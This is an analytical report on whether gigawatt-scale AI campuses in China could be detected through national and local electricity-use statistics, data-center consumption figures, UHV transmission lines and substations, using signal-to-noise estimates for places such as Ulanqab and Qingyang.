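# Detecting gigawatt-scale AI campuses in China's growing power system

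## A gigawatt AI campus set against China's power system

An AI campus is one or more neighboring buildings, under a single operator, that house the chips companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. A campus is gigawatt-scale when the whole site can draw about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. That is roughly Seattle's average electricity use, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a research organization that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

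A gigawatt AI campus needs power generation, transmission lines and cooling, so analysts who want to know how far a rival state's AI effort has come look for its campuses in electricity data, grid construction and satellite pictures. The size of China's power system makes this search harder. The country added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. How small a gigawatt looks depends partly on the comparison. It is 0.02% of China's generating capacity, but 2% of the growth in its peak demand between 2025 and 2026.

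### Why training sites have grown so large

Training a model takes thousands of chips working on the same calculation for days or months. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, grows about fivefold a year. It estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip analysts use as a unit of computing capacity. Two more years of fivefold growth would bring the largest training run to the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt.

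A developer could instead spread the chips over several places. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Spreading out lets a developer use spare power wherever the grid has some. Epoch AI's arguments for a single site are mostly practical. Links between distant campuses add points of failure, and a developer who builds in one place needs approval only once. Epoch AI's best guess was that training would stay centralized for two more years, though it called this far from clear. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

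A Chinese developer could split a gigawatt among five sites of 200 megawatts (MW, a thousandth of a gigawatt) each, which would provide the same total power without a gigawatt campus to find. Scarce power is a weaker reason to do this in China than in most countries, but a developer might do it just to avoid attention.

### What a campus draws

Two power figures for the same site can differ by a third or more, depending on what they include. IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone. Facility power covers the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses, and Epoch AI puts it 20 to 50% above IT power. For sites with Nvidia's GB200 servers, Epoch AI estimates that at peak the facility draws 1.4 times as much power as its IT equipment, the IT equipment 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the servers 1.53 times as much as the AI chips inside them. At those ratios,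 about 714 MW of each gigawatt of facility power goes to IT equipment, and only about 410 MW of that reaches the AI chips. When a company announces "a gigawatt", it may mean IT power, in which case the site needs 1.2 to 1.5 GW. The largest site in Epoch AI's database has 1,037 MW of IT power, so its supply has to be larger than that.

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A campus drawing one gigawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, but no campus runs at full power all year. A campus's load factor is the average power it draws divided by the most it can draw. Epoch AI puts this at 60 to 80%, because of idle time and maintenance, so a gigawatt campus would use 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year.

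*Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) gives a load factor of 0.82 for an AI computing fleet, from a model of its power use over 185 days. This is not quite comparable with a figure based on capacity, because it is relative to the highest load in the period. The fleet's load also grew by 39% from the first week to the last, which accounts for much of the gap between average and maximum load. Within a day, the load varied by only about 6%. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review, likewise treats training as a large and fairly firm industrial load at hourly resolution, even though power can drop within seconds toward an idle floor of 20 to 25% when much of the fleet pauses at once. Monthly and yearly statistics average out these dips, so the load appears nearly flat.

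Power capacity helps in judging a rival's AI effort because it limits how much computing a site can run. A site that can draw 300 MW cannot run a gigawatt's worth of chips, whatever its owner announces. Power is a less precise guide to how much computing a site actually has. The site with the most IT power in Epoch AI's database has 26% less computing capacity, in H100-equivalents, than the site with the most computing, because the two use different chips. A developer with less efficient chips needs more power for the same work, so equal gigawatts in two countries need not mean equal computing. A gigawatt is still a serious commitment in either country, since the cost model in Epoch AI's *Methodology* typically gives $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

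### China's power system in figures

A country's installed capacity is the most power that all its power plants could generate at once. China's was 3.89 terawatts (TW, a thousand gigawatts) at the end of 2025, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). It had reached 4.01 TW by the end of May, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), and 4.16 TW by the end of October, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*.

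Load is the power that users draw at a given moment, and peak load is its highest value in a period. China's peak load set four records in the summer of 2026. Chu (2026) reported 1.518 TW on July 10 and 1.551 TW on July 14 in *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity*. The fourth record, 1.56 TW, came on August 7, according to Xinhua's *China's peak power load hits another summer record* (2026). The average load in 2025 was much lower, at 1.184 TW, based on the annual consumption of 10,368 TWh reported in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026).

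China's installed capacity is about 2.7 times the highest load on record, but the National Energy Administration, the government's energy regulator, aims for a margin of only a little over 10% at the moment of highest load in 2030, IT之家 reports. The margin is much smaller than total capacity implies because solar panels produce nothing after dark and wind farms produce little on a still day. China's larger plants ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full output in 2025, or 36% of the year, according to pv magazine's account of the official data.

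The additions need the same discount, because much of the new capacity can't be counted on to carry load. China added 543 GW in 2025, according to AFP's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). That is about 1.5 GW a day, or a new gigawatt every 16 hours, which makes a gigawatt campus seem hopeless to find. But 80% of the new capacity was solar (315 GW) or wind (119 GW). In February 2026 the China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, expected more than 400 GW of new capacity that year but only about 100 GW of effective generating capability, roughly as much as it expected peak load to grow, as 廖 reported in *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (2026). Additions have also slowed. The Council counted 250 GW in the first nine months of 2026, or about 0.9 GW a day, according to 第一财经's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026).

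An AI campus needs power day and night, so electricity consumption is the fairer comparison. Chinese officials expect consumption to rise by about 600 TWh a year from 2026 to 2030, partly because of demand from computing, according to Xinhua's *China's annual power consumption increase to reach around 600 bln kWh* (2026). That is an average of 68 GW over a year, so by this measure China adds a gigawatt about every five days rather than every 16 hours. Growth in 2026 would be slower still, since the Council's October forecast of about 10,800 TWh for that year implies a rise of some 430 TWh.

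| One steady gigawatt compared with | China's figure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity, October 2026 | 4,160 GW | 0.02% |
| Highest peak load, August 2026 | 1,560 GW | 0.06% |
| Average load, 2025 | 1,184 GW | 0.08% |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 543 GW | 0.2% |
| Expected yearly growth in consumption to 2030 | 600 TWh, or 68 GW of steady load | 1.5% |
| Growth in peak load, 2025 to 2026 | about 50 GW | 2% |

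An analyst searching for a new campus is looking for a change in the power system, so the last two rows are the most relevant, and even there the campus accounts for only 1–2%. These shares slightly overstate how easy it would be to detect, because they assume that the campus draws a full gigawatt continuously. At a load factor of 70%, its share of consumption growth falls from 1.5% to 1%. Operators also open a campus building by building over months or years, so its demand rises gradually.

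China's power system is so large that a gigawatt AI campus is easy to supply as well as hard to notice. Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the United States to need up to 30 GW in total by late 2027, and compares that figure with countries' average power generation. It is about 90% of the United Kingdom's, half of France's and 2.5% of China's.

### Signal, background, noise and base rate

An apartment building might have one shared electricity meter that records 1,000 kilowatt-hours on an ordinary day. A tenant sets up an aquarium whose pump and heater draw a constant 35 watts, or 0.84 kilowatt-hours a day, which is the same share of the building's use as one gigawatt is of China's average load. The signal is the change in the measurement caused by the thing one is looking for, here the aquarium's 0.84 kilowatt-hours. The background is the level and trend on which the signal sits, here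 the 1,000 kilowatt-hours and their slow rise as tenants buy more appliances. Noise is the variation that the trend does not explain, such as a cold evening when heaters might add 50 kilowatt-hours.

Suppose the caretaker checked every apartment and found fifty small loads that had started that year and never switched off. Most would be freezers and internet routers. If one is an aquarium, the base rate is one in fifty, and the caretaker would nearly always be wrong to assume that a given load was an aquarium. For China, the base rate is the share of candidate sites that are gigawatt AI campuses, or the share of candidate changes in load that such campuses cause.

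The noise in China's electricity consumption comes largely from the weather. Households used 108.1 TWh in October 2026, 6.4% less than a year earlier, according to the monthly release from 国家能源局 (the National Energy Administration), *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). The administration attributes the drop mainly to abnormal heat in eastern and central China in October 2025, which had increased air conditioner use. The drop was about 7.4 TWh, ten times the 0.74 TWh that a gigawatt campus would have used that month at full power. October was not unusual. Household use in the third quarter fell by 16.5% in Anhui province and 16.2% in Hubei, as 第一财经 reports, and growth in total national consumption slowed from 5.5% in the second quarter to 1.6% in the third.

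Rounding alone is enough to hide a one-gigawatt campus in China's growth rate for electricity consumption. Officials publish the rate to one decimal place, and 0.1% of a year's consumption is 10.4 TWh. The most a one-gigawatt campus could use in a year is 8.76 TWh.

An analyst can reduce the noise by using temperature records to correct for some of the effect of a hot October, and by studying a single province or city, where background demand is smaller. Neither step raises the base rate of AI campuses among large new loads, because many other things draw power on this scale. Epoch AI compares the largest planned data centers to two aluminum smelters in the Gulf, of 1.2 and 1.6 GW, and smelters also run around the clock. If two gigawatt AI campuses reached full power in China in one year, they would make up about 3% of the 68 GW of new steady load.

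### Whether, where, how large and what for

Evidence about a campus can help establish whether it exists, where it is, how large it is, and whether anyone trains frontier models there. Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If China's consumption figures did somehow show an unexplained gigawatt, an analyst would know that a large new load existed and roughly how much power it drew, but not where it was or whether it was an AI campus or a smelter.

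Even sites that nobody is hiding can be missed. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database, which leans toward the United States, covered 46% of the AI computing in operation worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30 to 79%. Once somebody has found a site, its size is easier to estimate, mainly because the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its figures for IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so when it puts a site at one gigawatt, the true figure should be between 0.7 and 1.4 GW four times out of five. That accuracy depends partly on permits and company documents, which Epoch AI uses as a check where it can get them, and local practice on publishing permits varies widely around the world.

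The purpose of the campus is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Even after analyzing a site thoroughly, Epoch AI sometimes does not know who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies often rent computing under secret arrangements. The amount of power a site draws is little help, since *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* reports comparable power requirements for training and inference (running finished models for users). The review also reports that their power use varies differently over time, so a detailed record of a site's load might distinguish them. But the load of the fleet in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* varied much less than the live requests it handled, because chips waiting for work still draw power. An operator can also move the same chips from training to inference without changing the buildings, cooling or grid connection.

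## What China's electricity-use statistics can show

A one-gigawatt AI campus with a load factor of 80% uses about 7 TWh a year, or 0.07% of what China used in 2025. One percentage point of growth in national consumption is about 104 TWh, or 12 GW of constant load, so one campus is hard to detect in the national total. But officials also publish figures for some industries, provinces and cities, and 7 TWh would be a very large change in the smallest of these.

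### What officials publish

The main source is the monthly release from the National Energy Administration (国家能源局), which comes out about three weeks after the month ends. It splits national consumption into farming, industry, services and households, and adds figures for a few fast-growing categories, including internet data services, the closest to data centers. This category used 9.9 TWh in October 2026, 34.7% more than a year earlier, and 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of the year, up 40.8%.

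The administration reports January and February together, so an analyst gets at most eleven readings a year. Xinhua's *China's power use up 6.1 pct in Jan-Feb period* (2026), for example, gives a single growth rate for the two months. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes a separate monthly series on energy production. Its releases, such as *Energy Production in October 2025* (2025), cover only industrial enterprises above a minimum size.

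Below the national level, each authority chooses what to publish and when. Shanghai's 2025 total, 208.9 TWh, came out on May 26, 2026, in 上海市经济信息化委's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026). Guangdong's grid company is quicker and publishes quarterly. It counted 201.2 TWh for the first quarter of 2026, up 7.57%, but 聯合新聞網's *廣東第一季用電量增7.57%* (2026) describes the province's growth in internet data services as explosive without giving a number. IT之家's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%* gives a growth rate for Jiangsu's data services, 23.15% in October. People's Daily Online's *China's total power use exceeds 10 trillion kWh in 2025* (2026) reports that Hangzhou's nearly 100 data centers used 47.2% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Neither article gives the amount of electricity used, so an analyst can't calculate from these growth rates how many gigawatts Jiangsu or Hangzhou added.

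Prefectures and counties publish a yearly bulletin, often months late. Urad Front Banner, a county in Inner Mongolia, dated its 2025 bulletin June 15, 2026 (乌拉特前旗统计局's *乌拉特前旗2025 年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026)). A bulletin may also omit total electricity consumption, the one figure an analyst needs. Qingyang, a prefecture in Gansu province, belongs to one of the eight national computing hubs, the regions to which the government steers new data centers. 庆阳市统计局's *庆阳市2024年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2025) gives Qingyang's generating capacity and the energy use of its larger industrial firms, but not its total electricity consumption.

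### The signal-to-noise test

An analyst can compare these series with one ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = consumption the campus adds in a year ÷ standard deviation of unexplained growth

Both quantities are in TWh. At a load factor of 80%, a one-gigawatt campus adds 7.0 TWh a year and a three-gigawatt campus adds 21.0 TWh. Unexplained growth is the variation left after the analyst accounts for the trend, the weather and other known factors. Its standard deviation measures how much growth typically differs from what the analyst expected.

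At a ratio of 1, the campus adds no more than the series' typical miss. At a ratio of 2, chance alone would produce an equally large jump in about 2% of years, if the misses follow a bell curve. That may be good enough for an analyst who already suspects a particular place, but it's a poor standard for a national search, which would produce seven or eight false alarms a year across China's more than 330 prefectures.

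The ratio also assumes that the campus goes from zero to full power between one year and the next. If it opens over three years, each year's signal is about a third as large. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because a campus raises year-on-year growth only while its load is rising, and after that its consumption is part of the baseline.

### The national total

According to official figures, China's electricity consumption grew by 10.3% in 2021, 3.6% in 2022, 6.7% in 2023, 6.8% in 2024 and 5.0% in 2025. These rates compound to the average of 6.5% a year given in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the energy consultancy Rystad Energy. The annual rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, or about 260 TWh at today's level of consumption. The electricity a one-gigawatt campus uses in a year is about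 0.03 times this statistical noise.

This is somewhat unfair to the analyst, who could have explained part of the variation. The pandemic and the recovery from it account for much of the difference between 2021 and 2022. Weather also affects annual demand. Worldwide, electricity use rose by 4.4% in 2024, when heat waves pushed it up, and by about 3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

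Forecast errors give a better idea of what remains unexplained. In July 2026 the China Electricity Council expected consumption to grow by 5 to 6% that year, according to Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). By October its forecast implied growth of 4.2%, which is 1.3 points, or about 135 TWh, below the midpoint of the July range. The council had to make this revision even though it has the best access to the data and half the year had passed by July. If the noise is 1.3 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05 for a one-gigawatt campus and 0.16 for a three-gigawatt campus. A ratio of 2 would require about 38 GW of new campuses in one year, more than the 32 GW that Selvaraju and colleagues give for all of China's data centers at the end of 2025.

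Monthly growth figures are even noisier. Growth was 10.4% in October 2025, the highest rate of that year, and 6.2% in November, according to Xinhua's *China's power use sees steady growth in November* (2026). It was 6.1% in January and February 2026 combined, 1.7% in August according to China Daily's *Power consumption remains above 1t kWh* (2026), 1.2% in September and 1.6% in October. The standard deviation of these six readings is 3.7 percentage points. Weather explains much of this variation, but an analyst would have to account for nearly all of it to detect a load equal to 0.07% of a month's consumption.

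### Internet data services

The data-services category is less than 1% of the national total, so a campus should be far easier to see in it. The October release implies that the category used 63.4 TWh in the first ten months of 2025, including 7.35 TWh in October. If November and December were like October, it used about 78 TWh for the year. A gigawatt campus would add 9% to that.

The noise here comes from changes in the growth rate. Consumption in the category rose by 44% in the first half of 2026, to 49.4 TWh, according to Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026). Subtracting the half-year figures from the ten-month ones gives growth of 37% for July to October. An analyst who had expected 44% growth to continue would have overestimated consumption over those four months by 2 TWh, almost as much as a gigawatt campus would have used. A typical forecast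 error of 5 percentage points over a full year seems reasonable for a category changing this fast. That error is 3.9 TWh, which gives signal-to-noise ratios of 1.8 for one gigawatt and 5.4 for three.

These ratios are much better than the national ones, but they don't mean that an analyst could find a campus in the category. Most unexplained growth in national consumption has nothing to do with computing, whereas unexplained growth in data services comes almost entirely from data centers. An analyst could therefore learn something important about the sector from a jump of 7 TWh, but twenty 50 MW sites would cause the same jump as one gigawatt site. The category grew by 26 TWh in ten months, or 3.5 GW of average load, and that figure doesn't show how many sites account for the growth.

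The electricity-use data can still set an upper limit on the number of campuses. If the category covered every AI campus, that growth could account for at most four new gigawatt campuses running at 80% of capacity throughout those months, even if every other data center in China had stopped growing.

### Provinces and prefectures

A province or prefecture has a smaller background, but its percentage growth is more erratic because there is less other demand to offset a heat wave or a closed factory. The table assumes noise of 3 percentage points for a province and 10 for a prefecture. Unlike the national figure, these are judgments, and a reader who prefers 20 points for a prefecture can halve its ratios.

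| Series | Yearly use, TWh | Noise, points | Noise, TWh | Ratio, 1 GW | Ratio, 3 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, total | 10,368 | 1.3 | 135 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| China, internet data services | 78 (estimate) | 5 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Inner Mongolia, total | 500 (assumption) | 3 | 15 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Shanghai, total | 209 | 3 | 6.3 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Ulanqab, total | 60 (estimate) | 10 | 6 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
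| Ulanqab, data centers only | 8 (estimate) | 20 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 13 |
| Qingyang, total before the recent data-center growth | 10 (estimate) | 10 | 1 | 7 | 21 |

Inner Mongolia, a northern region with cheap power and many smelters, is about the worst province to search for a single campus. Its 500 TWh total is an assumed round number, but the ratio would stay below 1 for any total above about 230 TWh. Shanghai's ratio is twice as high, and its total is an official figure. A provincial total might reveal a three-gigawatt campus that opened quickly, but it would rarely reveal a one-gigawatt one.

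Ulanqab, a prefecture in Inner Mongolia, has attracted many data centers and also makes more ferroalloys than any other prefecture in China. Electric furnaces produce these iron mixtures, which go into steel. *Ulanqab* (2025), from the metals information service SMM, puts the industry's yearly output there above 80 billion yuan. Assuming each tonne sells for 7,000 yuan and takes 4,000 kilowatt-hours to make, that output uses about 46 TWh. Data centers and all other users bring the prefecture's total to roughly 60 TWh. A 15% increase in smelter output would raise the total by as much as a new gigawatt campus would. An analyst could correct for this with good monthly figures on ferroalloy output, unless a smelter and a campus started up in the same quarter.

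Ulanqab also has a separate figure for its data centers, which is much more useful than the total. They used 4.0 TWh in the first half of 2026, over 80% more than a year earlier, according to *89个数据中心进驻乌兰察布 耗水惊人恐加剧水荒* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. That is a combined average of 0.92 GW. A new gigawatt campus running at 80% of capacity would have added 3.5 TWh in the half-year, but the actual increase was only about 1.8 TWh. If the figure is complete, no new campus of that size can have run near full power throughout those six months. The table annualizes the 4.0 TWh to 8 TWh and allows 20 points of noise because growth is so fast.

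The same reasoning applies to Guian New Area, a development zone in Guizhou province with many data centers. IT之家 reports that these data centers used 3.37 TWh from January to October 2026, up 41%, and accounted for over 60% of the growth in the zone's electricity use. A one-gigawatt campus running at 80% of capacity would have used 5.8 TWh in those months, far more than all of Guian's data centers did.

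Local data-center figures can rule out a fully loaded gigawatt campus more firmly than they can confirm one. If Ulanqab's figure had risen by 3.5 TWh, an analyst wouldn't know whether one campus or ten smaller sites had caused the increase. The figures can rule out a fully loaded campus only if they include every site, and even then they can't rule out a campus that is complete but mostly idle.

Qingyang looks like the easiest place in the table to detect a campus. It has plenty of industry, with 12.1 million tonnes of crude oil and 9.1 million tonnes of coal recorded in its 2024 bulletin, but nothing like Ulanqab's smelters. The bulletin puts the energy use of its larger industrial firms at the equivalent of 1.24 million tonnes of coal. That would be 10 TWh if it were all electricity, but much of it is surely fuel. At the national averages implied by 中国信息报 (2026), households and services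 for Qingyang's 2.1 million people would use about 5 TWh. The city's total electricity use in 2024 was therefore probably between 5 and 15 TWh, and one gigawatt campus would have raised it by half or more.

But the new data centers are now adding noise there. 中評社's *中國西部小城崛起 成全球Token工廠* (2026) quotes an operator as saying that a medium-sized data center in Qingyang uses about 10 million kilowatt-hours a month. Officials planned to start some 22 data-center buildings in 2026. If each building is that size, together they would use 2.6 TWh a year. That is more than a third of what a gigawatt campus would use, and an analyst who didn't know about the buildings could mistake it for part of one.

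Local officials publish Qingyang's computing capacity but not its electricity use. Capacity rose from 114,000 P at the end of 2025 to 306,000 P in October 2026, according to 安 (2026), in *庆阳数据中心集群算力规模突破30万P*. One P is a quadrillion calculations a second, roughly what one H100 can do at the precision common in AI training. If Qingyang's chips were as efficient as H100s, they would need about 0.4 GW, including cooling. A comparison with Ulanqab gives a much higher estimate. Ulanqab had 220,000 P in November, and its data centers drew an average of 0.92 GW in the first half of the year, when it presumably had less capacity. At that ratio, Qingyang would need at least 1.3 GW, though some of Ulanqab's load is ordinary cloud computing, which adds little to its capacity figure. These estimates are too far apart to show whether Qingyang's data centers together draw a gigawatt.

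### How much electricity data centers use

Estimates of how much electricity China's data centers used in 2025 differ by much more than one gigawatt-scale campus would use in a year. A National Energy Administration report gives 170 TWh for the country's computing centers, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730 (2026). Selvaraju and colleagues give data centers 1.2% of national consumption, or about 124 TWh. These two estimates differ by 46 TWh, equivalent to about 5 GW of constant load. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026), puts the current share at about 2%, which would be a little over 200 TWh.

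The internet data services category, at about 78 TWh, is less than half of the administration's total for computing centers. The most likely reason is that it covers companies whose business is data services, while a bank's or telecom operator's server rooms are counted elsewhere. An AI developer's own campus could be counted in either place. A small change of definition could also look like a new campus. If statisticians moved 8% of the missing 92 TWh into the category, its reported consumption would rise by 7 TWh with no new chips running.

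Data-center capacity can be used to roughly check these electricity totals. Rystad's 32 GW of data centers would have run at an average of 61% of capacity to use the administration's 170 TWh, 44% to use Rystad's own 124 TWh, and 28% to use the 78 TWh in the data-services category. Epoch AI's range for AI data centers has 61% near the bottom, but ordinary data centers may well run lower, so 170 and 124 TWh are both believable. The 78 TWh seems to cover only part of the sector.

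The number of large clusters doesn't show whether China has gigawatt campuses either. The administration's report counts 42 computing clusters of 10,000 chips or more in 2025, according to Global Times (2026). Ten thousand chips need perhaps 15 to 20 MW with cooling, so a site can be included in that count with a fiftieth of a gigawatt campus's power.

### Whether faster growth makes a campus harder to find

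am730 reports that electricity use for computing in the eight national hubs has grown by an average of 39.5% a year over the past three years, and by 66.5% a year in the Inner Mongolia hub. At that rate, Inner Mongolia's consumption doubles about every 16 months.

The forecasts for 2030 are much further apart than the estimates for 2025. The administration expects computing to use 800 TWh, or 6% of national consumption, and China Daily gives Wood Mackenzie's forecast as 774 TWh. Rystad expects 289 TWh. Its forecast is lower partly because it counts projects companies have already announced, and Rystad says more are likely to follow. The administration's forecast requires growth of 36% a year from its 2025 figure, slightly below the hubs' recent pace, while Rystad's requires 19%. The gap between 800 and 289 TWh equals 58 GW of constant load.

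Faster growth makes a single campus harder to detect in figures for the whole sector. If the typical forecast error stays at 5 percentage points, the noise under the administration's definition would rise from 8.5 TWh in 2025 to 40 TWh in 2030, and the ratio of a gigawatt campus's electricity use to that noise would fall from 0.8 to less than 0.2. On Rystad's figures, the ratio would fall from 1.1 to 0.5. The error may be larger than 5 points in 2030, because forecasts differ so widely.

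To reach 800 TWh, computing's electricity use would have to grow by an average of 126 TWh a year, as much as 18 new gigawatt campuses would use running at 80% of capacity. An analyst would learn more from that growth about China's total computing capacity than about any one site. Total capacity may be more important, but an analyst couldn't tell from it whether a developer had gathered enough chips in one place for a very large training run.

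Faster sector growth changes the national total little, and weather and heavy industry would still cause most of the noise in it. Industrial use can also move against the trend. *今年前10个月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (王, 2026) reports that energy-intensive manufacturers used less power than a year earlier for three months in a row in the autumn of 2026.

### Figures compiled by the state under observation

The Chinese government compiles or controls nearly all of these figures, so it could conceal a campus by recording its electricity use under another industry or by having the prefecture stop publishing its data-center figure. It wouldn't have to falsify the national total, because a gigawatt is too small to show up there. Outsiders who didn't already know about the campus wouldn't notice either step.

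Ordinary revisions to China's electricity-use statistics are large enough to hide a gigawatt campus. The October 2026 release gives growth of 10.4% for October 2025 and 1.6% for October 2026, which compounds to an average of 5.9% a year, but it reports the two-year average as 6.1%. The gap amounts to about 3 TWh in the October 2024 total, roughly four times what a gigawatt campus could use in a month at full power. Statisticians probably revised the 2024 figure and used the old version in one calculation and the new one in the other. There is no reason to suspect deception, but a change of this size attracts no attention.

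Private power lines could cause another gap. Some Chinese data centers have a direct green-power connection, in which wind or solar plants supply a single user through a dedicated line. One site in Ulanqab takes 0.85 TWh a year through a 16-kilometer line, according to Xinhua. Electricity that doesn't pass through the public grid enters the statistics only if somebody measures and reports it. Operators have to report it if they want credit for using green power, but the operator of a secret site would not have that reason to report.

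Local officials mostly have an incentive to make their computing industry look large rather than small. Xinhua reports that Ulanqab had signed agreements for data centers with more than 25 GW of IT power by November 2026. With 20% extra power for cooling and a load factor of 80%, those sites would use about 210 TWh a year, as much as Shanghai. Ulanqab's data centers actually used only 4.0 TWh in half a year. Inflating that figure would be harder than announcing another project, because a grid company bills customers for the electricity they use.

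Some official figures can be checked against each other. Subtracting November from the eleven-month total in Xinhua's report gives 8,624 TWh of electricity use for January to October 2025. Working back from the figure for the same months of 2026 and its growth rate gives 8,625 TWh. Shanghai's report lists 109.1 TWh of local generation and 99.8 TWh from outside, which add up exactly to the city's consumption. These checks can expose careless falsification, but not an omission from both supply and consumption, such as when officials leave out a campus and its own power plant.

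Independent evidence is most useful for checking the larger claims. Foreign weather services' temperature records can confirm whether October 2025 was hot enough to explain a jump in air conditioning. An analyst can compare the administration's 170 TWh with Rystad's capacity estimate, although lists of projects rely heavily on announcements by Chinese companies and officials. An outsider can also estimate the output of power plants around a suspected site from satellite images of their cooling towers and chimneys, and compare it with the consumption that local officials report. That comparison could reveal a gigawatt of unreported consumption in a place like Qingyang, where background demand is only a gigawatt or two, but across Inner Mongolia the error in estimating the output of so many plants would be larger than the campus's consumption.

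## What new power plants, transmission lines and substations can show

Officials can't hide the towers and transformers that bring power to a campus, even if they leave the campus out of a statistical table. But China builds thousands of these a year, and almost all of them serve other users.

### From a western power base to a campus

One example of this route is a new line from Gansu province in the northwest to Zhejiang on the east coast, which was still under construction in mid-2026. It is an ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line. Such lines run at a minimum of 800 kilovolts (kV) for direct current (DC) or 1,000 kV for alternating current (AC), which reduces losses over long distances.

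The route begins at a power base, a group of wind farms, solar farms and coal plants that may cover hundreds of square kilometers. Satellite images show these plants clearly, and some paperwork is public. SMM's *UHV Projects in China* (2026) reports an environmental notice for 149.6 km of 750 kV lines that will link two Gansu power plants to the UHV line. The notice came out in March 2026, three months before the planned start of work. But new plants are very common in China, which added 543 GW of capacity in 2025. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs the network in 26 provinces and regions, completed 131 projects that year to connect wind and solar plants, according to its *社会责任报告 2025* (2026).

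The UHV line itself is even easier to see. One 135.6 km section in Gansu has 273 towers, or one every 500 meters, and about 115 km of it crosses the Tengger Desert, according to Power Line's *China's SGCC advances UHVDC project, expands UHV substation* (2026). China had completed 46 UHV projects (22 AC and 24 DC) with over 62,000 km of line by the end of 2025, according to Global Transmission's *China completes 46 UHV projects with 62,000-plus km lines by 2025*. State Grid finished six in 2025 and started nine. Those nine and the Gansu–Zhejiang line would put at least ten under construction in early 2026, few enough for an analyst to track individually.

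According to State Grid's figures, a typical 800 kV line can carry 8 GW and delivers 36 TWh a year, an average of 4.1 GW. A one-gigawatt campus with a load factor of 80% would use about a fifth of that energy.

At the eastern end, a converter station turns the DC into AC and feeds it into the provincial grid. Five UHV lines delivered over 160 TWh to Zhejiang in 2025, 22.3% of the province's electricity. Once this power mixes with the output of local plants, nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant to a particular user.

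The provincial grid then lowers the voltage in steps at substations, typically from 500 kV to 220 kV and 110 kV. Substations are also visible from above, but there are far more of them than UHV lines. In 2025, 2,071 of State Grid's projects at 110 kV and above passed their final environmental checks, almost six a day. Power Line's *China’s SGCC advances 500 kV grid expansion projects in three provinces* (2026) describes ordinary projects in Chongqing, Sichuan and Henan, one of which cost 1.338 billion yuan.

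Power finally reaches the campus through a substation. Engineers measure transformer capacity in gigavolt-amperes (GVA), which for this purpose are about the same as gigawatts. A gigawatt campus might have 2 GVA of transformers, so that half could fail without interrupting its supply. State Grid added 394 GVA in 2025, nearly 200 times as much. That total overstates the new demand State Grid can serve, because the same power passes through several transformers on its way to a user.

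### Why a new plant or UHV line is weak evidence

A new coal plant or UHV line near a suspected campus is very weak evidence of the campus, because both would probably exist without it. For example, State Grid expects the line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing to meet about a quarter of Chongqing's demand, which makes the project too large to have been built for any single campus.

The timing of UHV lines doesn't match that of AI campuses either. A large computing center takes 8 to 24 months to build, while planning and building an ordinary substation takes three to five years, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*. UHV lines are much larger projects, so planners usually choose their routes before an AI developer has chosen a site. China plans 15 new UHV DC lines for 2026 to 2030, which would help raise west-to-east transmission capacity above 420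 GW, Xinhua reports. State Grid expects its new lines to raise transmission capacity between provinces by 35%, according to Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra‑high voltage transmission lines by 2030* (2026).

Grid investment is also too large for one campus to affect it noticeably. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning agency, expects more than 5 trillion yuan ($740 billion) of grid spending from 2026 to 2030, Global Times reports. State Grid's share is 4 trillion yuan. Companies spent 639.5 billion yuan on grid projects in 2025 (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*), so yearly spending would rise by more than half on average if both figures cover the same work. Over half of the planned money will go to local distribution networks. The 1.338-billion-yuan project in Chongqing would be less than 0.03% of the total, and even a campus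 connection costing three times as much would be less than 0.1%.

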